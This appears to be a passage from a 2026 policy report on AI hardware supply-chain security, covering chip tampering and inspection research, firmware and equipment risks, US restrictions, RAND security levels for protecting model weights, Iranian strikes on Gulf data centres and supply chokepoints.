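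Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament the same day that Malaysia would accept US conditions on American companies but not similar ones on Chinese or other foreign companies. He said the condition was that American companies could export chips made in Malaysia only to the United States (The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026)). The November licences, however, mainly concern chips arriving in Malaysia, so either the two governments are discussing something broader or Anwar described the rule imprecisely.

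On 9 December, the chairman of Malaysia's investment agency, Tengku Zafrul Abdul Aziz, said he expected no short-term effect on existing companies, according to Malaysiakini's *US licensing rules for Nvidia chips unlikely to affect Malaysia* (2026). His forecast was preliminary, because the government had not finished its own study and had given companies a week to respond.

BIS is accepting public comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster expects the 12 million limit and the method of adding up linked data centres to be important to industry. BIS will then have about four weeks to change either one before existing operators need their licences.

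## Could chips, servers or data-centre equipment be tampered with?

Yes, though some parts are much easier to tamper with than others. Attackers have planted malicious code in servers' built-in software, spies have opened network equipment on its way to customers, and fake parts have reached American military systems. Laboratory work shows that a malicious circuit inside a chip would be hard to find, but nobody has publicly documented one in a commercial AI chip. Controls on smuggling and renting do not address tampering.

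### Where a hidden change could enter

| Stage | What a change could do | How hard it is to find |
|---|---|---|
| Design files | Put a hidden weakness in every chip of that design | Very hard if an insider or outside supplier made it, because the finished chip matches the file |
| Fabrication | Add or swap circuits, or make chips wear out early | Very hard, because the best inspections destroy the chip |
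| Packaging | Add a component or substitute a fake one | Moderately hard; X-rays can reveal extra parts |
| Firmware | Give an attacker control each time the device starts | Moderately hard if the device can prove what it is running |
| Server management controller | Let an attacker control the whole server remotely | Hard for ordinary security software, which runs on a different processor |
| Transit | Add a part or replace the firmware of one customer's equipment | Moderately hard; seals and records help |
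| Repair | Do the same to a machine already in use | Depends on how closely the owner supervises the technician |

The management controller is a small, separate computer on the server's main board. Staff use it to restart, update and monitor the server remotely, and attackers want access to it because it would give them the same control.

A change to the design file could reach every customer, including those in the attacker's own country, and many people would have a chance to notice it. Tampering with equipment in transit affects only a few machines, but the attacker can choose which ones.

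*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) lists corrupted AI models, planted backdoors and stolen information as possible results of malicious circuits in AI chips. To steal information, a chip has to send the data out through a network that its owner may be monitoring, which makes theft harder. A sabotaged chip could do damage without contacting the attacker, for example by failing early or making occasional arithmetic errors.

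### What laboratory tests have found

Engineers call a malicious circuit a hardware Trojan. The US Defense Department first discussed the danger publicly in 2005. *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, reports one of the most useful public tests of whether inspectors can find such circuits. One group made ten small changes to the design file of each of four real chips, so that it no longer matched the chip. This imitated tampering at a factory without the cost of making altered chips. Another group removed the back of each chip, photographed its lowest layer with an electron microscope, and used software to compare the pictures with the file.

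| Chip generation | Changes found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 10 of 10 | 136 | about 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 10 of 10 | 6 | about 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 10 of 10 | 15 | about 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 7 of 10 | 360 | about 36 hours |

A smaller number of nanometres (nm) means a newer generation with finer circuits. The inspectors found 37 of the 40 changes among 3.4 million cells, the standard blocks from which engineers build a chip. They found every added cell. The three changes they missed were all swaps of one cell for another on the newest chip. On that chip, they also raised about 50 false alarms for every real change they found.

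The abstract, which the cryptography association IACR (2022) published, says the results "spark optimism for the Trojan seekers". That is fair for chips of this age and size, but AI chips are much bigger and denser. The 28 nm images covered only 0.96 square millimetres, while the H100's die measures 814. At the same pace, one microscope would need

814 ÷ 0.96 × 36 ≈ 30,500 hours,

or about three and a half years. Several microscopes could share the work, but the H100's circuits are also much finer and would need sharper pictures.

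Sharper images may not be enough to detect tampering. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same images with a better comparison method and found all 40 changes. But in all four chips, they also found pairs of cells that do different jobs and look identical, or nearly identical, from the back. An attacker who knew about these pairs would swap only those. They showed in a simulated design that swapping a handful of these cells could disable a small processor's internal permission checks, but they did not manufacture the altered processor.

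The look-alike cells were most common in the 28 nm chip, and the researchers expect the problem to get worse in newer generations. They are extrapolating from four chips, none of them an AI chip. They also assumed that an attacker can only swap standard cells. If a whole factory is malicious and can do anything, they think no practical defence exists.

The proposed remedy is for designers to avoid the look-alike cells, so that any swap becomes visible. Doing this for the 28 nm design increased its area by only 0.013% and its power use by only 0.022%.

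Designers can also try to leave no room for a Trojan in a chip's layout. In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, four teams totalling 23 chip designers tried to protect layouts for a 7 nm process, which is much closer to those used for today's AI chips. Three attackers still found exploitable weaknesses in even the best-defended layouts. Checking a design for malicious or careless changes before manufacture is laborious, according to *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026), which surveys attempts to use AI for parts of the work.

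*Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (2026) describes how a foundry or design supplier could make an AI chip's arithmetic units age too fast, so that the chip passes its tests but makes errors later. *HAMLOCK* (2025) describes a backdoor that combines a change to the hardware with a change to the AI model, and recommends checking the two together. Buyers who inspect only one could miss such an attack.

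These studies are good evidence that tampering with a chip is possible and that current inspections could miss it, but they provide almost no evidence of how often it happens.

### Fakes, firmware and opened parcels

Counterfeits are the best-documented problem. Most people who sell them want money rather than secrets, but a buyer who can't spot an ordinary fake probably can't spot a skilled spy's tampering either. In 2012 a Senate Armed Services Committee investigation identified about 1,800 cases of suspected counterfeits in the defence supply chain, involving more than a million parts. In 2024 a US judge sentenced Onur Aksoy, a Florida businessman, to six and a half years in prison for selling fake Cisco network equipment from China and Hong Kong. Some of it ended up in sensitive military systems.

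There is also strong evidence that firmware can be tampered with. In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw, presumably accidental, in management-controller software from AMI, which supplies several server makers. The flaw let attackers take over a server remotely without a password, and by June the US cybersecurity agency CISA had confirmed that attackers were using it. In 2021 the Iranian security firm Amnpardaz reported that attackers had deliberately planted malicious code in the management firmware of Hewlett Packard Enterprise servers and used it to wipe disks.

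The clearest public evidence of interception in transit concerns the United States. In 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published a 2010 National Security Agency document describing how staff intercepted network equipment on its way to foreign targets, installed hidden surveillance devices, repacked the equipment and sent it on. The document was an internal account by the people doing the work, so it is much better evidence than a rumour or a laboratory test. It also helps to explain why Chinese officials distrust American chips.

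### The 2018 dispute over Supermicro boards

In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese military agents had hidden tiny chips on Supermicro server boards during manufacture in China. According to the article, which relied on 17 unnamed sources, the boards reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. If true, this would be by far the most serious known case of hardware tampering.

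Apple, Amazon and Supermicro all denied Bloomberg's report, and their denials were more specific than companies' statements about security often are. Apple said it had never found malicious chips in its servers. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre both said they had no reason to doubt the companies. Supermicro also hired an outside firm, which tested a sample of its boards and found nothing malicious. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and in 2021 published a longer article, this time citing a few named people who said they had heard about the matter from US officials or others involved. Supermicro rejected that article too.

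The attack Bloomberg described was technically plausible. In 2019 the researcher Monta Elkins showed that someone with about $200 worth of tools could hide a tiny chip in a commercial firewall. The companies' denials don't settle the question, because they had a commercial reason to deny the story and intelligence agencies might have wanted to keep an investigation secret. But nobody has publicly produced an altered board since 2018, which is hard to explain if so many companies received them. This counts heavily against the report, and policymakers shouldn't treat it as an established case.

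The 2026 smuggling indictment involves the same company, but it has no bearing on whether anyone altered Supermicro's boards.

### How secure boot and attestation work

The main defence against altered firmware is secure boot:

1. The manufacturer signs each version of the firmware with a secret key.
2. When the device starts, a small program that nobody can change after manufacture checks the signature.
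3. If the signature is valid, the firmware runs and checks the next piece of software in the same way. If it isn't, the device refuses to load the firmware.

Attestation lets a chip's owner check that the chip has loaded the expected firmware. The chip sends the owner a signed digital fingerprint of its firmware, and the owner compares it with the expected fingerprint. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence uses this method.

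Neither method helps if the manufacturer's key has leaked or if the manufacturer signed firmware with a serious flaw. The checks can also be faulty. In 2025 the security firm Binarly reported flaws that could let some Supermicro management controllers accept malicious firmware as genuine. Both methods also depend on the underlying chip, so a malicious circuit could send a correct fingerprint while doing something else.

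*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets requirements for AI data centres that may face the most capable state attackers. It asks buyers to test a sample of AI chips before accepting them. The tests check whether a chip keeps its memory separate from the rest of the server, produces valid attestations and rejects unsigned firmware. They would catch a missing or broken security feature, but probably not a circuit that stays inactive until it receives a signal.

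Sampling works much better against some attackers than others. Suppose a buyer receives 10,000 chips and tests 100 at random, with a test that always recognises an altered chip. If a factory altered all of them, the very first test would reveal it. If someone altered 1% of them, the chance of finding at least one would be

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

If a spy altered only ten chips in transit, the chance of catching one by destructively testing a small sample would be about 10%. Such laboratory tests can therefore be a sensible check on a foundry, but deliveries need seals, records and an attestation from every machine.

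Dorschel and colleagues put access controls and change records for the design file ahead of any inspection. They recommend electrical tests as a routine supplement and microscopes only for cases that justify the expense. That order makes sense because guarding a file costs much less than searching millions of cells for a change.

### The Pentagon's trusted factories

For many years the Pentagon tried to prevent tampering by controlling who made its most sensitive chips. From the early 2000s it paid for access to IBM's American factories and accredited other companies as trusted suppliers. This approach became harder to sustain as chip factories grew more expensive, because military orders are a tiny share of the market. In 2015 IBM handed its factories to GlobalFoundries, then owned by an Abu Dhabi state fund, and in 2018 GlobalFoundries stopped developing the most advanced processes.

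Around 2020, Pentagon officials began to promote a "zero trust" approach to chips. They would assume that no factory was safe, buy from commercial ones, and rely on design protections, production data and testing to show that a chip was sound. The Pentagon still kept some trusted production, and in 2024 the US government awarded Intel up to $3 billion to make advanced chips for defence in a protected part of its operations.

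The Pentagon's shift from supervising factories to testing chips was close to unavoidable for AI chips, because TSMC makes nearly all the best ones. But the new approach is only as good as the tests, and there is little public evidence of how good they are. The most careful published inspections only cover chips down to 28 nm, several generations behind an H100. The Pentagon may have better methods that it keeps secret. If it doesn't, it has replaced a factory it could supervise with tests that might miss tampering.

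### Power equipment

A data centre also depends on equipment that gets far less scrutiny than its chips. In May 2025 Reuters reported that US experts had found undocumented communication devices, including cellular radios, in some Chinese-made power inverters and batteries. An inverter turns the direct current from solar panels and batteries into the alternating current that the grid uses. Someone could use a hidden radio to bypass the owner's firewall and switch the inverter off, and switching off enough inverters at once could destabilise a grid.

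The report relied on two unnamed people, and it didn't name the manufacturers or give the number of devices the experts had found. The Department of Energy pointed out that undocumented functions aren't necessarily malicious. A manufacturer might fit the same radio board to every model and forget to list it. But remote shutdown is a danger even without hidden parts. Reuters also reported that in November 2024 someone in China disabled inverters in the United States and elsewhere, apparently as part of a commercial dispute between two suppliers.

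There is less evidence to support concern about batteries and transformers. In 2023, Duke Energy disconnected batteries at a Marine Corps base, which were made by the Chinese company CATL, after members of Congress objected. Congress has also barred the Pentagon from buying batteries from six Chinese companies starting in October 2027. In 2019, federal officials diverted a Chinese-made transformer to a national laboratory for examination but announced no findings. A transformer is mostly metal and oil, so an attacker would most plausibly target the electronics that monitor and adjust it.

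In July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, added foreign-made inverters to its "Covered List" of equipment that security agencies consider an unacceptable risk. The FCC refuses to approve new models of anything on the list. It added the inverters because a White House group had warned that foreign firms could "turn off the inverters or use them to collect and exfiltrate data" (FCC, 2026). The FCC's notice does not mention the reported radios.

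The ban covered inverters from every foreign country, including allies. On 20 August the FCC narrowed it to inverters that work in parallel with the public grid and can take a remote connection, wired or wireless. It also exempted models that qualify for a US manufacturing tax credit, which companies lose if they accept certain help from Chinese and other prohibited firms. The ban no longer covers an inverter that only supplies a data centre's own backup power and never runs alongside the grid. The Pentagon reasoned that the failure of such an inverter would have only local effects. That is reasonable for protecting the grid, but those local effects could still harm the data centre.

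The law firm Stoel Rives notes in *It Happened* that makers can win an exemption by committing to manufacture in the United States, whether or not their inverters are more secure. According to DLA Piper's *FCC adds foreign-made power inverters and advanced robotic devices to Covered List* (2026), models the FCC had already approved can still enter the country, and owners can keep using them. The listing therefore won't remove any hidden radios from inverters that are already installed.

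### Optical modules

Large AI data centres need huge numbers of optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light and back so that servers can exchange data over glass fibre. In August 2026 the Trump administration was drafting a ban on imports of new models of Chinese transceivers, according to China Economic Review's *White House drafts ban on Chinese data center devices* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report. Officials feared that Chinese firms could steal data, install malware or disrupt service.

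Fears about transceivers are plausible, since a transceiver handles all the traffic on its link. But the summary mentions no actual case, and encryption would stop a transceiver from reading the data, though not from blocking it.

The cost of a ban was much easier to see. Chinese companies shipped about two thirds of the world's optical transceivers in 2025, and in *FCC optics ban would hit US hyperscalers, Counterpoint says*, Stanciuc (2026) expected the largest American cloud companies to pay for a ban. Hendel and Desrochers (2026) reported in *Trump’s China crackdown could target AI data center gear* that industry officials were also anxious about how widely a ban would apply.

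In September the FCC completed stricter equipment rules but left out Chinese optical transceivers, according to Kwon (2026), in *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외…AI 데이터센터 업계 '안도'*, and Lee and Cheng (2026), in *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs*. The administration could still ban them separately, but it seems to have decided for now that slower construction of American data centres is a bigger danger than Chinese optics.

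### What US law restricts

| Measure | What it restricts | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Section 5949 of the defence act for fiscal 2023 | Federal purchases of products containing chips from SMIC, YMTC or CXMT | Starts on 23 December 2027 |
| Commerce's rule on foreign information technology | Technology deals linked to foreign adversaries, case by case or by category | In force since 4 February 2025 |
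| FCC Covered List | Approval of new models of listed equipment | In force; inverters added in July 2026 |
| FCC rule on components | Approval of devices with processing parts from listed companies | Adopted on 22 July 2026 |
| FCC limits on Chinese laboratories | Testing of equipment for the US market | Commissioners voted for them in October 2026 |
| Import ban on Chinese optical transceivers | New models for data centres | Reported as a draft in August 2026 |

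Section 5949 names the Chinese foundry SMIC and the Chinese memory makers YMTC and CXMT. These companies don't make Nvidia's processors, but a server also contains many cheaper chips for storage, power and control. Congress gave contractors five years to comply with the ban because they often don't know who made every small chip in their products. It also let them rely on their suppliers' certificates, which makes compliance practical, but one false certificate could let banned chips through. The section doesn't stop private data centres from buying the same chips.

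The Commerce Department has the broadest powers. A 2019 presidential order lets the Secretary review and block transactions in foreign information technology, and the department's final rule in the Federal Register is based on that order. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Issues Final Rule on ICTS Supply Chain Review Procedures* lists the categories covered, including equipment for critical infrastructure and some equipment for data hosting and computing. Commerce has already used these powers against Chinese technology in cars. In October 2025, five Republicans who chair House committees and subcommittees asked it to do the same for AI data-centre equipment, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Import Restrictions Sought on More Chinese Goods*.

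The 2026 measures came mostly from the FCC rather than Commerce. *Small Agency, Big Reach* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, suggests that the White House wanted to keep restricting China without another confrontation like that over the Entity List ownership rule. On this view, Commerce's tools were too drastic, partly because the United States needs Chinese optical modules. This is commentary, but it fits the decision to spare the transceivers.

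The FCC is an awkward agency for the job because its power comes from approving devices before they go on sale. Huawei couldn't get new devices approved, but until July 2026 other companies could build Huawei parts into theirs. The FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026) ended this for "logic-bearing" hardware, meaning chips and modules that process data. The rule covers only parts from named companies, not every part from a country, and applies only if the FCC would have rejected the same device from Huawei itself. Lerman Senter's *FCC Changes Equipment Authorization Rules* notes that it also excludes software and firmware, where the public evidence of real attacks is strongest.

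The FCC has proposed to fill part of that gap. It asked for comments on restricting listed companies' software and on making manufacturers disclose the hardware and software components in their products. These disclosures would help owners find affected machines after someone discovers a flaw, even one that tampering didn't cause.

In October the commissioners also voted to stop Chinese laboratories from testing equipment for the American market (Neenan (2026), *FCC Votes to Block Chinese Labs from Testing U.S. Equipment*). Chinese experts had already called the parts rule political in the state newspaper Global Times (Ma (2026), *FCC votes to bar devices with components from Chinese firms*). They have an obvious interest in saying so, but the inverter exemptions give their complaint some support.

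### Why smuggling gets more attention

Politicians can point to smuggling cases with defendants, warehouses and sums of money. There is no comparable case of tampering with AI hardware, and the closest reported one is disputed. China also plays a smaller part in making Nvidia's chips than in buying them, so lawmakers who worry mainly about China tend to focus on the buyers.

Some specialists also think the threat is narrow. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes hardware backdoors as "not necessarily a concern for most security situations", though highly relevant when the most capable states are involved. Most attackers have easier options, such as stealing an employee's password.

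However, the lack of public cases is weaker evidence here than it would be for smuggling. Moving thousands of servers creates invoices and customs records, but normal tests would not detect a good hardware Trojan. An intelligence agency that found one might also keep it secret to avoid revealing how it did so. The harm could be very large, because one change at a foundry could affect every chip of that design.

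Officials are probably right to spend more effort on smuggling than on malicious circuits, because the evidence for smuggling is much stronger. Neglecting firmware is harder to justify. Attackers are known to have exploited flaws in management controllers, and a ban on Chinese parts would not fix flaws in American products. Requiring signed firmware, attestation and prompt updates in government data centres would address attacks that have already happened, wherever the servers were made.

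## How are data centres guarded against theft and attack?

Most AI data centres have guards, locked doors and cyber defences that can keep out ordinary criminals. The leading American AI companies probably can't yet stop a determined state from stealing their models. Guards and locks also gave no protection when Iranian drones hit data centres in the Gulf in 2026.

### What an attacker wants

The most valuable thing in a data centre may be the file containing a model's weights, which hold most of what its developer paid for. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, cited a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and an estimate that running a model cost less than half a cent per 750 words. Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief can also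 remove the model's safeguards and pass on an unrestricted version.

Other attackers might want to use a data centre's computing power, but a large training run would take chips away from paying customers, who would notice. A state that wants a lot of computing power can get it more reliably by smuggling or renting chips.

An attacker who only wants to destroy the cluster doesn't need to get inside, so most measures against theft are useless.

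### RAND's five security levels

RAND's report sorts defences against weight theft by the attacker they should stop. Companies and officials now widely use its scale.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of hardware and site measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Processors that block malicious code; ordinary cloud security |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Guarded buildings; weights only on servers, never on laptops |
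| SL3 | Cybercrime groups, terrorists and dishonest employees | Dedicated machines for weights; regular searches for intruders and hidden devices |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Confidential computing; hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervision of everyone who enters |

Each level includes the measures from the levels below it. RAND also recommends two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because a state may know of flaws that nobody else has found. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

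The levels are based mainly on interviews with about 30 experts, not on tests. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A claim to have reached SL4 or SL5 is therefore much harder to judge than a claim to have reached SL2.

### How hardware can protect the weights

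Encryption protects weights on a disk or a cable, but a chip normally has to decrypt them before it can use them. Someone who controls the server could then copy them from memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this:

1. The chip sends an attestation of its identity and firmware.
2. The owner of the weights checks this proof and releases the decryption key only if it is correct.
3. The chip decrypts the weights in memory that the rest of the server can't read.
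4. The chip encrypts any sensitive data again before sending it elsewhere.

Nearly all of RAND's experts saw this as an important next step, though it wasn't ready for commercial use in mid-2024. Current chips still have gaps. According to the SL5 draft, memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on protections in the server's ordinary processor, and commercial designs aren't meant to stop someone who physically attacks the chip.

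Maintenance staff are a serious risk. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device, which is a good reason to search technicians and ban personal electronics. The SL5 draft would require two people to be present in the most sensitive areas and would have companies interview the staff they vet and their references. It leaves open whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help.

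Limits on outgoing data are a last line of defence. They work because weights are huge, while a model's basic design is small enough for an engineer to remember. Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes and the hardware lets out only 100 kilobytes per second. Even an attacker who used the whole connection would need

2,000,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 20,000,000 seconds,

or about 231 days. But a popular chatbot needs a much higher limit. If 100,000 people each receive 200 bytes of text per second, the limit has to be at least 20 megabytes per second, and the same theft could take as little as 28 hours. This helps to explain why RAND's experts argued so much about such limits. They suit a research cluster much better than a public service, unless the operator also checks what is going out.

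### Where the leading companies stand

OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, according to security reviews that the Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the ratings to two unnamed people. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) describes both companies as below SL3. The difference matters because SL3 is the first level that should stop a dishonest employee.

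The ratings are second-hand, but they fit other estimates. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 article, puts frontier companies at roughly SL3. *Security*, a May 2025 talk published by the research group FAR.AI, estimated that most were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3. Security therefore seems to have improved by about one level in a year and a half, while the models became much more attractive to thieves.

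### Can anyone reach level 5?

In 2024 RAND thought SL5 was not yet possible. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from AI companies, wants companies to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. Its draft standard, published in March 2026, focuses on requirements that take years to meet, such as new buildings and chips.

Under the draft, the most sensitive weights would stay in a "weight enclave", an isolated area within one building. Staff would have to carry large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted storage devices. Companies that want to train one model across several distant data centres might find this unworkable, because the sites normally exchange data constantly.

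A narrower version may be possible sooner. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes SL5 buildings that only run finished models. They would keep software fixed and use data diodes, which let information flow in only one direction. RAND now believes that companies or governments could build such a facility with proven technology. This only partly conflicts with its earlier view, because the new design gives up much of the connectivity and flexibility that a commercial service needs. The facility is still only a design, and RAND recommends building prototypes.

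### What the US government requires

No general US rule requires AI companies to reach a particular RAND security level. President Biden's January 2025 order on AI data centres on federal land would have made companies there follow government standards for protecting buildings, equipment and model weights. President Trump revoked it that July. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) objects to the old order's diversity and climate requirements, but revoking the order also removed its security terms. Agencies can still put security terms in individual leases.

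The administration has started on voluntary standards instead. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a July draft from the US standards agency, examines threats and makes basic recommendations. Wiley Rein, in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), describes the draft as carrying out the AI Action Plan's call for high-security data centre standards. According to NIST's agenda (2026) for a workshop the same month, RAND presented an SL3 standard and a government team presented a framework for a security standard.

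New standards are needed because the existing ones were not written with such attackers in mind. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, from the American think tank FAI, finds that existing standards rarely include enough protection against spies who pick up signals leaking from equipment, except at classified sites. Ordinary monitoring tools may also be too slow for the amount of data moving through an AI cluster.

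BIS has gone further with data centres abroad, because it can attach conditions to chip exports. In January 2025 it replaced its 2024 programme for validated foreign data centres with new versions under the Diffusion Rule. These required operators to meet FedRAMP High, a demanding US government standard for cloud security, or an equivalent. RAND lists that standard as one of many SL4 measures, so an operator could meet it and still be far from SL4. The programme's status has been uncertain since BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule in May 2025.

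### The Gulf agreements

The United States has approved large chip sales to the Gulf case by case. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates agreed with the United States to build a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi and to align its security rules with American ones, partly to prevent chips from being diverted. That November the Commerce Department said that G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi state-backed one, could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips. Both had to meet strict security and reporting requirements, but Commerce did not publish the details.

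At 60,000 TPP per chip, each approval comes to

35,000 × 60,000 = 2,100,000,000 TPP,

or more than two and a half times the basic limit for a whole country under the Diffusion Rule. As of December 2026, advanced chips for both countries still need a US licence, so Washington can refuse further shipments if a buyer breaks the terms. It has much less power over chips that have already arrived.

The agreements are also meant to keep Chinese technology out. Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a republished CNN article, reports that six Gulf states have promised over $2 trillion of AI investment in partnership with the United States and must give up comparable Chinese technology in return. That may reduce the risk of Chinese spying, but Helima Croft of RBC Capital Markets told CNN that siding with the United States had exposed the region's AI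 facilities to Iranian attacks.

### The strikes on Gulf data centres

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the UAE belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Another strike damaged an AWS site in Bahrain. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, calls this the first physical attack on public cloud infrastructure. AWS reported structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting. Banking and payment services failed, according to *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026).

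AWS divides each region into availability zones, separate groups of data centres, so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. The March strikes impaired two of the three zones in the UAE and one in Bahrain (Abuwasel, 2026, *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes*). The design copes well with a fire or a power cut but badly with an enemy who can choose several targets in the same small country.

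In April a second Bahrain zone went down, which took the whole region offline. Iran attacked the Bahrain site again with missiles on 21 July and claimed to have destroyed it, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). CNN reports that satellite images showed extensive damage. On 15 September AWS said that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or in one of the UAE zones. Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* that most customers had already moved elsewhere, many using backups.

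These were general cloud sites, and nobody has publicly reported the loss of a large AI training cluster. But the strikes show that protecting model weights from theft can conflict with protecting them from bombing. RAND wants companies to keep few copies of their weights, because each one is another target for thieves, but a company that fears bombing needs at least one copy far away. An encrypted backup in another country, with the key stored elsewhere, would reduce this conflict but not remove it.

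Iran justified the July attack by saying that Amazon provides cloud services to US military intelligence. Amazon has Pentagon contracts, but RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew in March whether the buildings it hit were used for military work. A data centre with both civilian and military customers can be a lawful target if the military benefit outweighs the civilian harm, but an attacker usually can't tell who is using it. This is an argument for running military AI in separate buildings, even if that costs more.

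### How governments and insurers responded

The most visible official response was a US military attack on an Iranian data centre. RUSI notes that the EU, Britain and the United States already treat data centres as critical or essential infrastructure, but says most governments still need to find out which vital services depend on which data centres. It also asks whether governments should require physical protection for foreign-owned sites.

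Such a requirement could have only a limited effect. Philip Wray of the insurer MSIG USA told CNN that data centres are essentially giant warehouses, and that builders can't do much to harden them against bombs and drones. Stopping drones depends mainly on air defences, which governments control.

The annual cost of $100 million of insurance against war and terrorism in the Gulf rose from $250,000 before the war to $5 million by April 2026 (Hoffman, 2026, *The cost of ‘war insurance’ in the Gulf has risen 1,900%*). At the April price, five years of premiums would add up to a quarter of the insured amount. The most cover a developer could buy for one data centre fell from $3 billion to about $100 million. At the average price of Megaspeed's chips, about $34,000, a 35,000-chip cluster would cost nearly $1.2 billion, so insurance would cover only about 8% of the chips' value.

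Some losses may also end in court. In *Middle East conflict could become costliest political violence loss on record*, the British law firm Browne Jacobson expects more scrutiny of the line between war and terrorism and of insurance policies that exclude war. Insurers may have underestimated the total risk, too. Rosanes (2026), in *AI data center boom is concentrating risks brokers haven't fully mapped*, reports that research by the broker Howden found war, natural disaster and liability risks building up at the same sites in ways that individual insurance programmes miss.

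### Who should pay for protection against states?

It seems fair to expect AI companies to pay for protecting the models they profit from, but they will tend to spend less on security than the public would want because they don't suffer all the harm a theft causes. If a hostile state steals a model that can help with cyberattacks, the victims may be hospitals or power companies that never bought anything from the developer. Companies are especially likely to underspend if competitors spend less and release new models faster.

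A legal requirement for all leading companies would deal with the competition problem. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* recommends a standard that starts with current best practice and becomes stricter in stages, which governments could then apply to their own purchases and include in export conditions. It also calls for public funding for neglected research, such as how to stop chips from leaking secrets through their power use or radio signals. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* goes further, proposing a national effort to reach the top security level.

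Public money is easiest to justify for things that companies can't do well by themselves, including intelligence about foreign hackers, more thorough staff vetting and air defence. RAND and the SL5 draft both say SL5 may need government help. Subsidies are much harder to justify for SL3, which only requires a company to withstand attacks by criminals and its own employees. Companies that spend billions of dollars on chips can afford that, and a subsidy would reward those that put it off.

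### Is it too risky to put large clusters abroad?

Supporters of the Gulf projects point to cheap energy, plentiful investment and the chance to keep Chinese technology out. These advantages have survived the war, and Gulf governments remain committed to AI. Model weights kept in the United States could also be stolen, since hackers can reach a poorly protected network from anywhere.

But a foreign site adds risks that are hard to remove. RAND warns that companies find it much harder to protect model weights in countries whose intelligence services use state power against targets on their own soil. A host government could pressure local staff or demand entry to the building, and an American licence condition might not stop it. The Gulf sites are also within range of Iranian missiles and are now very hard to insure.

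The risk depends greatly on what the cluster does. If it runs older or freely available models for local customers, a successful attack would be expensive but would give a rival little that it couldn't get elsewhere. Putting the weights of the most capable unreleased models there is much harder to justify while their developers are still at about SL3. BIS could license operators to import chips for ordinary services but require SL4 or better before they store the most sensitive weights.

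## What if the supply of chips or materials is cut off?

A complete blockade of Taiwan would probably stop most deliveries of new AI chips within weeks, and replacing the lost factories would take years. A Chinese ban on mineral exports would usually cause damage more slowly, because manufacturers keep some of the minerals in stock and need only small amounts. But China has already imposed such bans, while a full blockade is still hypothetical.

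### Where the weak points are

| Product or material | Main location | Approximate share of world supply |
|---|---|---|
| The most advanced processors | Taiwan | Over 90% (2023) |
| Advanced packaging for AI chips | Taiwan | Most; no reliable public figure |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korean companies | 80% (2025) |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | Netherlands (ASML) | 100% |
| Newly produced gallium | China | 99% (2025) |
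| Newly produced germanium | China | 69% (2025) |
| Refined rare earths for magnets | China | Over 90% |
| Permanent magnets | China | Almost 95% |

The gallium share comes from Schnebele (2026), in *Gallium*, a US Geological Survey summary. The germanium figure comes from a consultancy quoted in 观察者网's *价格涨近10倍，西方折腾三年还绕不开中国* (2026), a Chinese article that relays Reuters reporting. The last two rows come from the International Energy Agency's *New projects, partnerships and policies are needed to address supply chain risks*. Taiwan's share of advanced processors has probably fallen a little since 2023, because TSMC has opened a factory in Arizona.

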